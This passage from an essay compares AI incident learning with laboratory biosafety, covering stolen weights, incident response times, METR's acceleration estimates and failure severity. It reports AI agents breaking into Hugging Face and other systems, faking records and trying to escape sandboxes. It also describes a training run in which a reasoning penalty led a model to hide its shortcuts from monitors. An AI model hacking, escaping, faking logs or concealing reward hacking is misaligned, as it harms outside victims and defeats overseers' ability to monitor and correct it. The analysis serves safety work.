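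These differences rule out copying NIH's method of enforcement, but they don't rule out every kind of laboratory regulation. The select agent rules bind private companies too, and a legislature could pass similarly binding rules for AI. Private funding explains why developers don't already face such rules, but it doesn't mean the rules would fail.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A laboratory that ends a project can sterilise its vials and check that the steriliser worked. If someone steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, the developer can't delete the copies or find out how many there are. Any later fix reaches only customers who use the model on the developer's computers. Someone with a copy can keep the old version and try to remove its safeguards.

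Stolen pathogens aren't easy to recall either, since a thief can grow more from a trace. They are worse in one respect, because a virus can spread on its own, while a frontier model needs powerful chips and a lot of electricity. Stolen weights also lose some of their value as better models appear, and defenders may have those better models. Smallpox samples can remain dangerous for decades, as the 60-year-old vials on NIH's campus showed.

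Newer models can limit some of the harm from a stolen older model. In hacking, for example, defenders can use them to find and repair the flaws the older model would exploit. Newer models offer less protection against weapons. If a stolen model can already help someone make a deadly pathogen, releasing a better model next year does not make that help less dangerous.

If a model is stolen, an investigation might show how the thief got in and help the company protect its next model, but it can't restore control over the stolen one, because the thief can make copies.

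### How quickly can a company learn from an incident?

AI models change much faster than the hazards in a chemistry laboratory. After the 2010 explosion at Texas Tech, five years passed before the Chemical Safety Board accepted the university's changes. The compound that exploded was no more dangerous in 2015 than in 2010, so a limit on how much students could make was still useful.

The table gives some examples from 2026, with dates, combining Willison's timeline and the events at OpenAI and Anthropic with two METR reviews: METR (2026), on Anthropic's February risk report, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

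| Starting event | Later step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May: an OpenAI agent attacks the software store | 4 July: an outage prompts OpenAI to start repairing the store | 57 days |
| 11 July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July: OpenAI identifies its models as the source | 9 days |
| The same break-in | 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 days |
| April: a Claude model breaks into a real organisation's systems | July: Anthropic notices | About three months |
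| February: Anthropic issues a risk report | 8 May: METR publishes its criticisms | More than two months |
| 15 July: the date of the models that Anthropic's August risk report covers | 5 November: METR publishes its review of them | 113 days |

In the last case, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. When a warning arrives 113 days later, the company may have already replaced the model.

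Companies can develop new models before they learn these lessons. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks twice as long as those the previous leader, GPT-5.2, could complete, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 only two months earlier. OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, 34 days after the first attack on the software store. The new model could use the same store and read the messages that agents had left there. By the time the security team repaired the store in July, it was dealing with this new model.

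#### METR's estimate

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and analysing Anthropic's index of combined scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

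The exact figure is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the index give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a few weeks before METR's assessment, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Anthropic may be ahead, or the companies may be measuring different things.

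Outsiders who see only released models may underestimate how fast AI R&D is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

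When AI models improve faster, a safety lesson stays useful for less time. Suppose a company takes 60 days to investigate an incident and change its practice. If its models are improving at twice the earlier pace, they gain as much in those 60 days as they once did in 120. The company would have to finish in 30 days to keep the models from improving more during that work than they did at the earlier pace. It would have 46 days at the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the earlier pace, and 20 days at the high end, 3 times.

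The amount of work to supervise may be growing even faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a model's abilities depend on both computing power and the methods used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better methods require experiments as well as researchers' labour. If those two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure:

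(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra then adjusts for the easiest discoveries running out and estimates a speed-up of about tenfold, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. Cotra acknowledges that each step adds uncertainty. But if researchers do ten times as much work, a safety reviewer who still reads at the old speed can check only a tenth of it.

AI can also speed up safety work, as it did when the outsiders at OpenAI used it to sort through the agents' records. Other steps depend on people. Someone has to decide whether an event matters, victims need time to check their systems, and lawyers may argue over what outsiders can publish.

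Some lessons also still apply after a model is replaced. A filter designed to catch one model's mistakes may fail on the next, but a rule against restarting a test before knowing why the agents tried to get out applies to any model. A slow investigation is therefore still worth finishing if its findings concern permissions, alarms or who can stop the work.

### When a penalty hides the behaviour

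Attempts to correct an AI model's bad behaviour can make that behaviour harder to detect, whereas monitoring a laboratory's airflow doesn't change how a virus behaves.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example that Google published in October 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's safety report that Cheng quotes.

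During the run, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on hacking-related terms would have thought the model was improving.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, more than four times as many.

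In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why.

The result resembles what happens when a laboratory punishes people for reporting mistakes, which makes reports rarer without reducing the number of mistakes. A technician, however, hides a spill because they fear what the supervisor will do. Training adjusts a model's weights to make penalised text less likely, which can happen without any fear or intention to deceive.

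Biologists see something similar when they grow a virus in rising doses of a drug and only the resistant virus survives. But resistance doesn't affect the room's airflow gauge, so staff can still tell whether the room is containing the virus. A developer that penalises a model's reasoning may make that reasoning less reliable for monitoring the model. It then needs other evidence, such as network records that the model can't alter, to learn whether the behaviour has stopped.

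### Why AI failures can be easier to investigate

AI developers can keep a more complete record of what happened before an accident than laboratories can. They can log every command an agent gives and every file it opens, so Anthropic could search in July for a break-in that nobody had noticed in April. Someone investigating a laboratory infection often depends on the memory of a worker who may be seriously ill, and can't go back three months to look for a splash that nobody saw.

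The quality of the records depends on what the company decides to keep and how it protects them. Agents at OpenAI faked some of their records. Even so, the outside investigators could read what individual agents had done and written, which is far more evidence than investigators normally have after a laboratory accident.

AI developers can also repeat an event by restarting the same model on the same task and changing one thing. Suppose 1,000 agents get a task they can't complete, and 20 of them try to reach the internet. The developer adds an option to report that the task is impossible and runs another 1,000 agents, and only five try to reach the internet. If the option had no effect, a drop that large would happen by chance about one time in 490. The experiment might take a day, whereas a laboratory doing 100 operations a week would need 20 weeks to observe 2,000 operations.

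These numbers are invented, and real reruns have limits. Models don't respond identically each time, so a single rerun proves little. A developer can't repeat an attack on a real company, and a model may recognise a simulated version of that company as a test. A company may also decide that a model is too dangerous to run again, as OpenAI did with the model that led the July attack.

AI companies can also study many near misses at little risk. An agent that fails to escape a sandbox usually harms nobody, and a developer can run thousands of agents in the time a laboratory takes to schedule a safety drill. Laboratories would have to endanger people or animals to get comparable data about infections. AI companies already have much of the kind of evidence that biosafety specialists have spent years asking for.

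### Which failures are too severe to wait for?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is much less severe for some failures than for others.

| Failure | Are there enough cases to learn from? | What happens if developers wait for it? |
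|---|---|---|
| A model cheats on a test | Yes; OpenAI calls this common in training | Usually little harm |
| An agent tries to leave its sandbox | Yes, if developers look for attempts | Little harm if another barrier holds |
| A model gives a customer bad advice | Yes, across millions of conversations | Usually limited harm, though sometimes a death |
| An agent breaks into another organisation | A few, each worth a detailed investigation | An outsider bears the damage |
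| A thief copies the weights of a highly dangerous model | No | Nobody can recall the copies |
| A model helps someone cause an epidemic | No | People die in large numbers |
| Agents escape and nobody can shut them down | No | The developer may get no second chance |

Developers can learn from the first three by trying a change and counting what happens. They should investigate every break-in closely, but it would be irresponsible to allow more of them just to improve the statistics. For the last three, they have to predict how each failure could happen and test each barrier beforehand.

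A failure can also become more dangerous as models improve, so a company can't assume that it is safe to learn from just because it was safe last year. When a weak model escapes a sandbox, it does little harm and gives the developer a useful warning. The same escape by a model that can break into well-defended systems could be a disaster.

Learning from an attempted escape is safe only if a second barrier stops the agent when the first fails, and a single flaw might defeat both barriers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that its security controls must be independent of one another. OpenAI's agents had used a single system, the software store, both to exchange messages and to escape.

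Common failures may also have different causes from catastrophic ones. For example, failures in Anthropic's visa applications don't indicate whether a thief could copy its model weights.
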